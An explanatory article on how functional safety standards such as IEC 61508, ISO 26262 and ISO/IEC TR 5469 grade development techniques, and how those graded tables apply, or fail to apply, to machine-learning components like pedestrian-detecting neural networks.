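# Graded technique recommendations for machine-learning components in safety standards

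## Technique tables in IEC 61508 and what differs in a learned component

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. One example is a thermal sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor. Heat-resistant insulation may protect people from the same hazard without detecting the heat or taking any action, but the introductory guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* does not count it as functional safety.

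The central standard in the field is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. It has seven parts, of which Part 3 covers software, and committees for process plants, railways, machinery and other industries have based their own standards on it. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a set of lecture notes for engineering students in Norway, writes that when programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety functions. Engineers could trace and check relay wiring, but software was harder to inspect, its faults could stay hidden until a rare operating condition triggered them, and there was no agreed way to develop it for critical use. IEC 61508 was in large part industry's answer to those doubts. Much the same doubts now apply to learned components, which are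 software components, such as neural networks, that get their behaviour from training on data.

### Systematic failures and the four levels

A relay can fail because it wears out, and engineers can estimate how often that happens from the records of similar relays. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, the design or the data, and every copy of the system has the same mistake. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. A program with a wrong threshold gives the wrong answer each time the triggering input arrives, and so does an identical backup.

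IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels (SILs) to specify how dependable a safety function must be, with SIL 4 the highest. Each level has a numerical target. For a function that has to act less than once a year on average, the target is a probability of failing when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, it is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The bands below come from Lundteigen's notes, and the last column comes from the arithmetic in the next few paragraphs.

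| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours that show, with 95% confidence, a rate below the band's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

A shutdown function with a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻³ is in the SIL 2 band and may fail on about one in 200 demands. If the plant needs it once a year, the accident it guards against should happen about once in 200 years. Some industries refuse to plan on SIL 4 because they think it is unrealistic, but railway signalling depends on it.

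As Lundteigen explains, the SIL also sets how much effort and rigour developers must apply to architecture, software, procedures and tools. This second use is the one that matters for software. It is needed because a programmer cannot work out from a failure probability how to write a program, and because the probability leaves out some kinds of failure.

### Why testing cannot carry the higher levels

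Why not simply test the software until the number is proved? Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true probability is below p needs n large enough that a clean run would have been a fluke, with a chance of 5% or less, if the probability were really p or higher:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p for small p.

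For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. The same rule holds for continuous operation, with hours in place of trials and a failure rate in place of p. To show a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, a tester therefore needs about 3 million hours without a failure, which Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, converts to a little over 342 years. For SIL 4 Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, arrive at 300 million hours. (Their figure for SIL 1, 3 million hours, is ten times the one in the table because they take the strict end of that band.)

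Even with a thousand copies running at once, each would need to run for 34 years in conditions that match real use to reach the SIL 4 figure, and a change to the software would cast doubt on whether the earlier hours still count. One failure raises the amount of testing required from 3/p to about 4.7/p. Ladkin regards it as well-known science that testing the finished software cannot establish that it meets any requirement above SIL 1, and in practice not even SIL 1.

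For a function that acts only on demand, the upper limit of SIL 4 is a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, and showing that it meets this limit would take only 30,000 trials without a failure. But each trial has to be a realistic emergency, independent of the others and drawn in the proportions in which emergencies really occur. The people who choose the trials are usually the same people who failed to foresee the case that matters.

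The 30,000 figure also applies to learned components, where p is often an error probability per input. About 30,000 independent test images without an error support a claim of less than 10⁻⁴ per image. Test sets of that size are common, but that error rate is far from meeting a SIL. A camera component that handles ten images a second sees 36,000 an hour, so an error probability of 10⁻⁴ per image means 3.6 wrong images an hour on average. The rest of the system may tolerate isolated errors, but it will not tolerate a run of them on the same pedestrian, and successive images of one pedestrian are not independent trials.

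### How a technique table works

Since nobody can measure software against the higher targets, IEC 61508-3 turns to the way developers make it. Annex A contains a table for each stage of the work, from the software safety requirements through architecture, programming language, testing and later modification. Each row names a technique, refers to a description in Part 7 and gives one grade per SIL. There are four grades:

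- HR, highly recommended. A developer who leaves the technique out must explain why.
- R, recommended. According to Lundteigen, a developer may choose another technique of similar capability without a justification.
- A dash, for no recommendation either way.
- NR, not recommended. A developer who uses the technique anyway must justify it.

Some hardware tables in Part 2 have a mandatory grade and also give a required effectiveness (low, medium or high) for each technique, but the software tables have neither.

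Table A.2, on software architecture, shows the kind of techniques the tables contain. It includes fault detection, error-detecting codes, the modular approach, traceability between requirements and architecture, and static allocation of resources. The rows here come from A.2 and from Table A.3, on languages and tools. The grades for A.3 are from Lundteigen.

| Row | Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
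|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.3, row 2 | Strongly typed programming language (the compiler checks how the program uses each kind of data) | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| A.3, row 3 | Language subset (programmers avoid error-prone features) | – | – | HR | HR |
| A.2, row 5 | Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |

Row 6 of Table A.2, dynamic reconfiguration, is also NR from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

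Letters after a row number mark alternative techniques. A developer needs only one technique from the group but has to justify the choice. Rows with plain numbers have no listed alternatives. Row 3 of Table A.2, for example, runs from 3a to 3g and includes failure assertion programming (the program checks its own conditions as it runs), several kinds of independently designed monitor or duplicate, and a design that keeps no memory of past inputs.

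According to Omron's *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended*, a support page from a maker of industrial controls, developers must select techniques appropriate to the SIL but may use ones that appear nowhere in the tables. They have to document their choice even if they follow every grade. If they depart from an HR or NR grade, they should also set out the rationale during safety planning and agree it with the assessor, the independent person or body who judges whether the project meets the standard.

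The 2010 edition added Annex C to give such a rationale some structure. The handbook chapter *Meeting IEC 61508 Part 3* describes the annex as a framework for justifying alternatives to the listed techniques. For each table in Annex A, Annex C lists the properties its techniques are meant to achieve. For a requirements specification, these include completeness, correctness, freedom from ambiguity and suitability as a basis for testing. A developer who wants to use an unlisted technique can then argue that it achieves the same property about as well.

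Annex C has a scale of rigour for "about as well", which the 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), reproduces. Its levels, R1 to R3, are unrelated to the grade R. R1 means no objective acceptance criteria, or limited ones, as in field trials or black-box testing based on judgement. R2 means objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as tests with a coverage measure. R3 means systematic reasoning that the property holds, such as a formal proof. The annex calls for at least R1 at SIL 1 and SIL 2, R2 where available at SIL 3, and the highest rigour available at SIL 4. However, IEC (2010) classes Annexes B and C as informative, meaning they are guidance, while Annex A is normative, meaning developers must comply with it.

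### The row on artificial intelligence

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) takes row 5 to mean that the standard advises against AI in general at SIL 2 and above. So does *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices. Lundteigen goes further and tells students that the 2010 edition does not permit AI.

The row's title limits it to fault correction, and *AI at work* (2021) accordingly describes the SIL 1 entry as a neutral grade for AI functions that correct errors. Braband and Schäbe quote the description in Part 7, which concerns AI-based systems that forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance and supervision, with rules that "might be derived directly from the specifications". This describes a rule-based tool that repairs a control system while it runs. The committee presumably graded it next to dynamic reconfiguration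 because a system that rearranges itself after a fault is hard to predict. Braband and Schäbe point out that a learned component inside the control system would be a feature of the design, not a reaction to its faults. In any case, NR is not a ban, since a developer may use the technique with a justification.

So the broad reading is wrong about the row, but I would not call it wrong about the standard's difficulty with learned components.

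*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists the Annex C properties that the committee thought AI might harm: correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour, and a verifiable and testable design. Each is hard to achieve with a neural network, regardless of what row 5 was meant to cover.

### How developers make a learned component

Take a warehouse truck that must stop for people, with a camera and a neural network to find them. Developers first collect images, the dataset. Human annotators then draw a box around each person and name what is in it; the boxes and names are the labels. The developers divide the images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the network, the validation set to compare versions and decide when to stop, and the test set to estimate how well the chosen version does on images it has not met.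 ("Validation" is a trap for readers of both literatures. In functional safety it means checking the finished system against its safety requirements.)

The network itself is a formula full of adjustable numbers. Braband and Schäbe write a very simple one as

F(x) = Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where x is the input, here the brightness of each pixel, φ is a fixed curve, and the v, w and b are the numbers that training has to find. Larger networks stack many such layers. Training starts with arbitrary numbers, compares the output with the labels, and shifts the numbers a little in whatever direction reduces the average error, over and over. Then the developers freeze the numbers and install them with the code that evaluates the formula. This is the deployed model. A theorem guarantees that a network with enough terms can come as close as one likes to any continuous function. That is a guarantee that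 good numbers exist, and no help in knowing whether training found them or whether the images were the right ones.

In a conventional safety function, a reviewer can follow a requirement down to the code and back. In Lundteigen's notes, for example, the requirement to trip a reactor on high pressure becomes a particular pressure sensor on a particular input channel, a piece of shutdown logic and a particular valve. "Stop for people" cannot be broken down this way, because engineers can specify a distance and a reaction time, but nobody can write out which patterns of pixels are a person. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. No set can cover every possible input, so the specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on the assumption that the component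 responds sensibly to inputs that lie between the examples.

The code that evaluates a learned component's formula is short and ordinary, and reviewers can hold it to the usual coding rules. But the component's behaviour is determined by the formula's numerical parameters, possibly millions of them. No single parameter stands for "person" or "stop", so reviewers have no logic to read.

A learned component can make odd mistakes. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Annotators also miss objects or misplace boxes when labeling data. Training lowers the average error, so it tends to reduce accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones. Rare cases can become common when the system is used somewhere new. For example, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may be used on quite different patients elsewhere.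 Developers can add a detector for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. But its measured accuracy will hold in use only if the unfamiliar inputs they thought to test resemble those that later occur, and they cannot check this before deployment.

Braband and Schäbe want assessors to treat a learned component's errors statistically and count them toward the random dangerous failures that the SIL allows. Yet a frozen network gives the same answer to the same image every time, and its errors come from data and design, so by the usual definition they are systematic. The main difference from conventional software is in what developers can aim for. With conventional software, they try to remove every fault that matters, and the tables list ways to do so. With a learned component, the National Academies find, significant error rates remain because the method is statistical.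 Developers then have to show how large the rates are and where the errors occur, which again requires the 3/p arithmetic that they were supposed to avoid by using the tables.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that simple rules for choosing measures by SIL can hardly work for machine learning. It instead proposes an assurance argument, a structured case that the measures chosen for one system are sufficient. Making that case still requires knowing what each measure achieves, because every step needs evidence. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, says it is still an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical uses.

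### Five questions for any graded list

Engineers have used the IEC 61508 tables for more than 25 years, and their fairly specific complaints suggest five criteria for judging a newer list.

1. What sets the level? In IEC 61508 it is the harm. Braband and Schäbe draw the control system as a black box: analysts determine the SIL from the consequences of failure and from whatever else could reduce the risk, and they get the same answer whether the box contains relays or a neural network. A nursing robot that gives out medicine surely needs a SIL, while an assistance system that a human can always override normally does not. A list that relaxed its level because the technology was difficult would have the matter backwards.

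2. What evidence supports a grade? For the software tables, very little that anyone can point to. Ladkin (in 2010) knew of no reliable figures for highly dependable software that depended only on the methods used. The British firm Praxis had tracked its own code for decades and reached error rates up to a hundred times lower than the one to three errors per thousand lines typical of critical industrial software. But such figures also reflect a company's culture and the continuity of its staff, so they cannot support a grade for a technique on its own. The labels make it worse. "Formal methods" covers hundreds of different methods, and "reliability block diagrams" is one specific calculation. This is one expert's criticism and not a survey, though he reports some consensus among specialists that the tables are vague.

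3. What may a developer claim after following the list? Less than the SIL number suggests. The Omron page warns that the tables "are not checklists" that guarantee systematic safety integrity, and that no algorithm for combining techniques will ensure success. A developer who has followed the SIL 3 column can claim SIL 3 care in development. A failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour is a different claim, and Ladkin sees no demonstrated connection between the two. Ladkin would have developers state which techniques they applied, with which tools, and what property of the software each one established.

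4. What may a developer substitute, and on what showing? IEC 61508 allows almost anything that an assessor accepts. This lets a good new technique in without waiting for a committee, but it puts great weight on the assessor. The standard recognises as much in its rules on independence: at SIL 1 an independent person may do the assessment, and at SIL 4 only an independent organisation has the HR grade. The yardstick is soft all the same. The 61508 Association found Annex C general enough that it wrote more specific criteria of its own, and it tells assessors to accept alternatives that "meet the spirit" of the standard. For a learned component the difficulty is greater, because an assessor has to judge equivalence to techniques whose own effect may be unknown.

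5. How do the authors keep the list current? Slowly, in this case. Twelve years separate the first two editions, and the third was still in preparation when IEC (2025) issued a draft of Part 4, on definitions. A lecture in the University of Edinburgh's *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024) describes many of the listed techniques as out of date and the formal methods as all substantially revised or superseded. Ladkin complained that between editions the national committees offered no guidance, which left the field to commercial training courses. Row 5 is under review for future editions, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unchanged reprint of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469. The railway industry has chosen a quicker repair. A 2026 draft amendment to its software standard, *Railway Applications*, would leave the table's row on AI and machine learning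 in place and explain what it covers, including that the table does not strictly apply to support tools.

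## The 2017 and 2018 proposals to adapt ISO 26262's method tables

Carmakers work to ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard derived from IEC 61508. Its Part 6 contains graded method tables for software. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada examined how much of Part 6 would still apply if training on data replaced programming. Theirs appears to be the first systematic attempt. They worked from the 2011 edition, which was replaced by the second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), four months after their main report, but the problems they found remain.

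### How ISO 26262 grades techniques

Engineers on a vehicle project first rate the risk of each hazard and give it an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A (lowest) to D (highest), or mark it QM if ordinary quality management is enough. Every requirement they derive from a hazard inherits its ASIL, including requirements for software, whether programmed or learned.

Part 6 calls its techniques "methods" and has three grades: ++ for highly recommended, + for recommended, and o for no recommendation either way. It has no counterpart to the NR grade in IEC 61508, so no row can advise against a learned component. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, use the table on error handling as their example:

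| Row | Technique | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Static recovery (for example, going back to an earlier good state or repeating the calculation) | + | + | + | + |
| 1b | Graceful degradation (the system gives up minor functions to protect the important ones) | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| 1c | Independent parallel redundancy (differently built software runs side by side) | o | o | + | ++ |
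| 1d | Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

At ASIL C only graceful degradation has the top grade, and at ASIL D redundancy has it too. Salay and colleagues write that an ASIL D item "would also require" redundancy. This slightly overstates the requirement, because letters after a row number mark alternatives here, as in IEC 61508, and developers may justify a different combination.

### What the 2017 analysis counted

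Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in Part 6. Of these, 34 concern single software units and the rest concern the architecture that connects them. They assumed that a learned component would be one unit inside a conventionally programmed architecture, and sorted the 34 unit-level techniques by whether engineers could still use them on such a component.

Some techniques apply unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box. A tester can try boundary values on a neural network without knowing what is inside. Fault injection also applies, since engineers can break links in the network or change its weights at random. Other techniques need adapting. In a walk-through, for instance, colleagues read the code together line by line, which they cannot do with a network. The remaining techniques do not apply to learned components. For example, the rule "No multiple use of variable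 names" is irrelevant to a trained network because it has no variable names.

About 40% of the 34 techniques fell into the last group, and the share was similar among highly recommended techniques. Many highly recommended techniques applied unchanged, but mostly at the lower ASILs. The percentages for highly recommended techniques varied between ASILs, with a standard deviation of up to 13 percentage points. The tables would therefore give a developer of a learned component the least help at the highest ASILs, where the risk is greatest.

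Salay and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards imperative languages such as C and Java, in which a program is a sequence of commands that change stored values. They add that the same bias hinders functional and logic programming, which are mature alternatives that don't involve learning.

The 40% deserves some caution because it counts rows. The group's 2018 report divides the 34 rows into ten design principles, eight verification techniques, five kinds of test, four notations, four ways to derive test cases and three coverage metrics. The design principles are coding rules such as "no recursions" and "limited use of pointers". If none of the ten applied, they alone would make up 29% of the total. The figure would have been much smaller if the committee had put the coding rules in one row.

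### The 2017 recommendations

Salay and colleagues made five recommendations to the committee, and only the last is about the tables.

They wanted a wider definition of hazard, to include harm from the way people behave around automation. A driver who trusts an assistance system too much may stop watching the road although nothing has malfunctioned. They wanted developers to use fault-detection tools made for machine learning, since a bad training set is a fault that ordinary software cannot have. (The resulting failure, a wrong output for some input, is of a familiar kind, so they would have left the standard's failure analysis alone.)

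Next, they proposed that whether a complete specification is required should depend on the function. Engineers should program any function they can specify fully. For other functions, such as recognising a pedestrian, they should specify what they can, set requirements for the training data and measure its coverage. The proposal would also have made fault tolerance compulsory at high ASILs, on the grounds that better data would probably never bring the error rate low enough, because the number of examples needed grows very rapidly with the number of ways in which inputs can vary.

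They also advised against end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Such a system has no separate units to assess, and any internal structure an analyst finds may change when developers retrain the network.

The final recommendation is that the committee describe techniques by intent and maturity. For example, the rule on variable names exists to prevent confusion, so the standard could call for accepted techniques that increase clarity and leave the details open. Annex C of IEC 61508-3 already partly does this with its lists of properties. The proposal shares that annex's weakness, which is that somebody must decide which techniques count as accepted, and in 2017 there were hardly any candidates for machine learning.

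### The 2018 adaptation

A year later, two of the three authors, Salay and Czarnecki, tried to write the missing text. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) assesses every software requirement in Part 6, but only for components trained on labelled examples. They counted 83 techniques, the earlier 75 plus eight coding guidelines.

They name two obstacles: learned components lack a complete specification, and people cannot interpret them. To estimate the damage, they scored the verification and testing techniques at each ASIL *a*:

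S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here C(m) is 1 if technique m is still usable and 0 if it is not, and R(m, a) is 1 for a + and 2 for a ++. The error-handling table can serve as an illustration. If redundancy were the only technique lost, the score would be 1 at ASIL A and B, 4/5 at C and 4/6 at D, for an average of 0.87. The actual averages were:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
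| No specification, but engineers can interpret the component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A network that detects pedestrians faces both obstacles, but each row covers only one. Its score in each column can be no higher than the lower of the two figures, so at most about a quarter of the verification and half of the testing would remain. The weights are a convention, since nobody has shown that a ++ should count twice as much as a +. However, the scores hardly differ between ASILs, so other weights would probably give similar results.

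The table below summarises what Salay and Czarnecki decided about the existing rows.

| Rows in Part 6 | Decision |
|---|---|
| Coding guidelines (8) | Not applicable, though low complexity, clear diagrams and naming conventions could make a model easier to interpret |
| Design principles for units (10) | Not applicable, and no replacement available |
| Notations for unit design (4) | Kept |
| Error detection (6) and error handling (4) | Kept, but plausibility checks and external monitors reach only as far as the specification does |
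| Deriving test cases (4) | Kept, and extended to the whole dataset |
| Unit tests (5) | Four kept, with fault injection adapted; comparison of model and code dropped |
| Structural coverage (3) | Similar metrics suggested for networks |
| Verification of units (8) | Mostly kept, on condition that research makes models easier to interpret or check |

They also reworded three requirements and wrote twelve new ones. The first new requirement is that developers must program a function unless only machine learning can perform it. For example, "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be specified, so developers should program it using radar or laser sensors. "Detect pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be specified, but developers can sometimes replace it with the stricter obstacle requirement, since a car that stops for every obstacle also stops for people.

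Three new requirements for data are that developers collect a dataset, verify it against its specification and quantify its uncertainty. Two more concern the choice of model, and another requires an analysis showing that every feature the model uses is causally related to the output. Average brightness, for example, may correlate with the presence of pedestrians in one dataset without being causally related to it. For training, developers must analyse how far training conditions differ from real use, how they handle drift over time, whether the training objective reflects safety, and how they prevent the model from memorising its examples. They must also build any known constraints into the training. The last three requirements concern how developers split the data and validate the model, and whether each test passed or failed for the right reason.

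### Three rows before and after

Under requirement 6.4.1 of ISO 26262, the software safety requirements must cover every software function whose failure could violate a technical safety requirement. Salay and Czarnecki keep this wording and add that the requirements must have two parts: the strongest partial specification of behaviour that developers can write, and a specification of the dataset.

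A partial specification is a rule that holds for all inputs, including those nobody collected. One kind is an invariant, F(g(I)) = F(I), where F is the component, I is an image and g is a change that should not affect the output, such as moving the image one pixel to the right. Another is a necessary condition, such as requiring that anything the component calls a pedestrian be less than 8 feet tall. The 2017 proposal set this limit at 9 feet. A third is a sufficient condition, such as the rule that anything upright with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, suitably connected, is a pedestrian.

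These conditions differ greatly in value. The height rule can only remove false alarms, but missing a pedestrian is the error that kills people, and only a sufficient condition can expose a miss directly. To check a condition about heads and legs, a program must first recognise those parts in the pixels, which is as hard to specify as recognising pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest avoiding it with models built from body parts, but developers still have to train such models partly from examples.

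**Measuring test coverage (requirement 9.4.5).** The original requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, based on the statements executed, the branches taken, and a stricter metric for the conditions within each decision. If coverage is too low, they must add tests or give a rationale. Salay and Czarnecki note that researchers had proposed similar metrics for neural networks, such as the share of neurons that the tests activate. Their reworded requirement adds only that new test cases must comply with the dataset specification, and it still refers to the old table of three metrics. A developer who followed it exactly would measure branches in the short program that evaluates the network and learn almost nothing about the network itself.

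Under row d of requirement 8.4.4, developers avoid using one variable name for two things. The adapted version has no such row, and Salay and Czarnecki list the absence of agreed design principles for learned components as a gap. The nearest substitute is a new requirement to choose the most interpretable type of model that can still do the job. A developer who picks a less interpretable type than necessary has to justify the choice in the assurance argument. None of the other eleven new requirements has a similar substitution rule.

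Requirement 9.4.3, on unit testing, fits learned components badly even though its wording can be kept. Salay and Czarnecki take it to mean that every failure on the test set is serious at every ASIL, because programmers can always remove a software error on a known input. Elsewhere, Salay and Czarnecki accept that learned components normally fail some of their tests and write that the tolerable error rate depends on the ASIL, but they give no rate for any level.

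### Why the new requirements have no grades

None of the new or reworded requirements has an ASIL grade. All are plain "shall" statements, so the data requirements are the same for ASIL A and ASIL D. The principle that rigour should match the ASIL remains, but there is no guidance on what greater rigour would involve for data, model choice or training. For example, it is unclear whether ASIL D calls for more images than ASIL A, or for two people to label each one.

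There were good reasons not to invent grades. Salay and Czarnecki describe machine-learning engineering as immature, with little consensus on most of its best practices. They relied on their own reading of the standard and on published research, and ran no trial comparing a team that followed the new requirements with one that did not. The 2017 sorting of techniques also relied on expert judgement, though the authors published their row-by-row data so that others could disagree with it.

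They then moved from tables to a framework for estimating and controlling perceptual uncertainty, meaning how far a vehicle can rely on the output of its sensors and networks. The University of Waterloo's project web page, *AssuredAI*, describes the framework, which includes seven factors that influence this uncertainty.

Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke (2024) later supplied grades. They added three life cycle phases to ISO 26262 (preparing data, training the model and deploying it) and matched test techniques to desired properties such as robustness. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter (SCSC, 2025), Iyenghar describes how they arrived at recommendations for ASIL A and B. They borrowed the R1 and R2 levels of rigour from Annex C of IEC 61508-3, and selected both the properties and the source standards by "expert judgment". They left higher ASILs for future work. Vasudevan, Abdullatif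 and Kabir (2024) also limit their certifiability analysis to low-risk automotive applications.

CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) provides some evidence that the scheme is useful. CARIAD is Volkswagen's software company and employs two of the paper's three authors. Volkswagen teams already use the scheme, and one developer credits it with helping to find gaps in the data selected for a model. This is a real benefit, but it does not test whether the grades themselves are sound.

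### Five safety concepts instead of new rows

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, instead looked for provisions already in functional safety standards and asked how a learned component could use them. They scored each of their five concepts from 0 to 3 on development work, hardware cost, difficulty and work after retraining, so a lower total is better.

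| Concept | Main condition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A separate monitor stops the system or substitutes a safe output | The monitor is independent and meets the full SIL or ASIL | 7 |
| Three or more learned components back each other up | They differ in inputs, or in models, data and development teams | 11 |
| An independent body assesses the learning process | Developers keep evidence for each practice, and better explanation tools arrive | 7 |
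| Developers measure the rate of dangerous outputs | The rate meets a target for the SIL | 5 |
| The component has proved itself in use | Software and chip stay identical for perhaps a year or more, with no retraining | 5 |

Morikawa and Matsubara consider the monitor the most applicable in practice. The learned component then needs no integrity level, because the monitor takes over the safety requirement. However, the monitor is a conventional program and must be able to recognise the danger itself. If it can detect that the network has missed a pedestrian, the developers had little need of the network for safety. The design works best where a simpler test is enough, such as whether anything is in the way. Salay and Czarnecki had proposed much the same design in 2018 under the name "safety envelope".

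For the failure rate, Morikawa and Matsubara borrow a formula from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people near machinery:

P > 1 − L/D

P is the probability that an output is within the safe range, L is the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of times per hour that the system depends on the output. The minimum P given for SIL 3 is 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which fits L = 10⁻⁷ and D = 4. Demonstrating this minimum with 95% confidence would take 120 million independent trials without a dangerous error, by the 3/p rule.

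The paper's example avoids this burden by assuming that errors in a measured distance follow a normal distribution. The safe range would then have to extend about 5.6 standard deviations on either side of the mean. A few thousand measurements can show that the distribution is roughly normal near the mean, but they give almost no information about errors that far out, which are the ones that matter. The score of 5 therefore looks optimistic. The scores are the paper's own rough estimates, and it lists lack of experience as a difficulty with this concept.

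### What later standards took up

The emphasis on specifying inputs and data has lasted. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has clauses on refining the definition of the input space, deriving requirements to manage uncertainty, and combining quantitative targets with qualitative arguments. These clauses resemble the Waterloo proposals but may not derive from them. ISO/PAS 8800 does not carry over the ASIL grades, and CARIAD notes that it does not define how a learned component achieves an ASIL.

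Process assessment is now covered outside the safety standards. Morikawa and Matsubara adapted Automotive SPICE, the car industry's scheme for judging how well a supplier runs its software development. The consultancy Omnex (2026) now lists a machine-learning extension among the one-day courses for SPICE assessors.

ISO 26262 itself has not yet changed. ISO reviewed and confirmed the 2018 edition of Part 6 in 2024, and the German standards institute DIN lists October 2024 as the start of work on a revision in its project register entry *Road vehicles*. In January 2024, the testing company UL expected the third edition to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and add guidance on training data, with publication in 2027. Omnex now gives a publication date of the second quarter of 2028 and still counts the validation of learned components among the gaps the committees need to close.

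## ISO/IEC TR 5469: the IEC 61508 tables applied to AI

The Waterloo researchers had asked which techniques in the car industry's tables still work on a learned component. A joint ISO and IEC committee later asked much the same question about the tables in IEC 61508, and published its answers in January 2024 as ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a set of workshop slides by Egawa and Mariani (2022), mentions a liaison with the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508, so the committee's reading of the tables carries some weight.

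TR stands for technical report, a type of document that informs but sets no requirements. The wording of TR 5469 tends to obscure this. In a June 2022 draft, developers "can" follow the existing safety life cycle for a model whose numbers an engineer chose by hand, but in the published text the life cycle "is followed". The editors made many such changes, and readers often have to guess whether a sentence describes common practice, recommends something or merely mentions it. Ladkin warns that the status of such a document matters less outside the committees, because courts look to IEC documents for the profession's view of its own practice, whether or not they contain requirements.

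Kindermann (2023), one of the drafters of TR 5469, describes its modest aim in a mailing-list post, *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*. It was meant to give AI and safety specialists a common language, since they did not even mean the same thing by "risk". He concedes that the document gives no clear metric for the integrity to expect. A successor that will contain requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation.

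### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI along two axes. The usage level describes where the AI is used and what it can affect. The technology class describes how well engineers know how to make it safe.

- **Class I.** Engineers can develop and review the element with existing functional safety standards. A simple linear formula with hand-chosen numbers is an example. So is a learned formula, if it is simple enough for engineers to analyse and verify afterwards.
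- **Class II.** Existing standards cover part of the work, and developers can find additional methods for the rest. The drafters put both of their worked examples here, a network that detects pedestrians and one that measures distances for a warehouse robot.
- **Class III.** Existing standards do not cover the element, and nobody knows methods that would give it the properties it needs. The drafters name no particular system, but the warehouse network would belong here if its developers had no way to verify its distances.

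The class therefore depends on the known methods as well as the design, so a network could move from Class III to Class II without anyone changing it. A component also usually spans several classes. The compiled libraries that run a neural network are Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

The drafters' Table 1 combines the two axes:

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Class I | Class II | Class III |
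|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additions | No suitable methods known |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to decide (for example, diagnostics) | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additions | No suitable methods known |
| B1 | Only in development tools, but the resulting function can decide automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additions | No suitable methods known |
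| B2 | Only in development tools, with no automatic decisions | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additions | No suitable methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additions | No suitable methods known |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

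"No suitable methods known" leaves a developer with nothing to show an assessor, though it is not a ban, because a technical report cannot forbid anything. For usage levels A1 to C, TR 5469 also allows only learning that ends before the system goes into use. At level D, the AI may keep learning in operation.

The entries are the same for usage levels A1 to C. The table treats an AI that decides to stop a machine the same as one that only helps with diagnostics, although the drafters allow the additional requirements to differ. The table also omits the SIL, so a Class III element gets the same entry at SIL 1 as at SIL 4. Between usage levels, the entries change only from C to D, and that boundary is easy to misplace.

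Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, describe a system that helps operators while a ship takes on hydrogen fuel. If there is a leak, the system estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings, forecasts how the gas will spread, and displays the forecast with confidence bounds. A separate conventional system shuts everything down automatically when the gas becomes concentrated enough to burn. Flehmig and colleagues chose Level D because the AI has no part in this shutdown.

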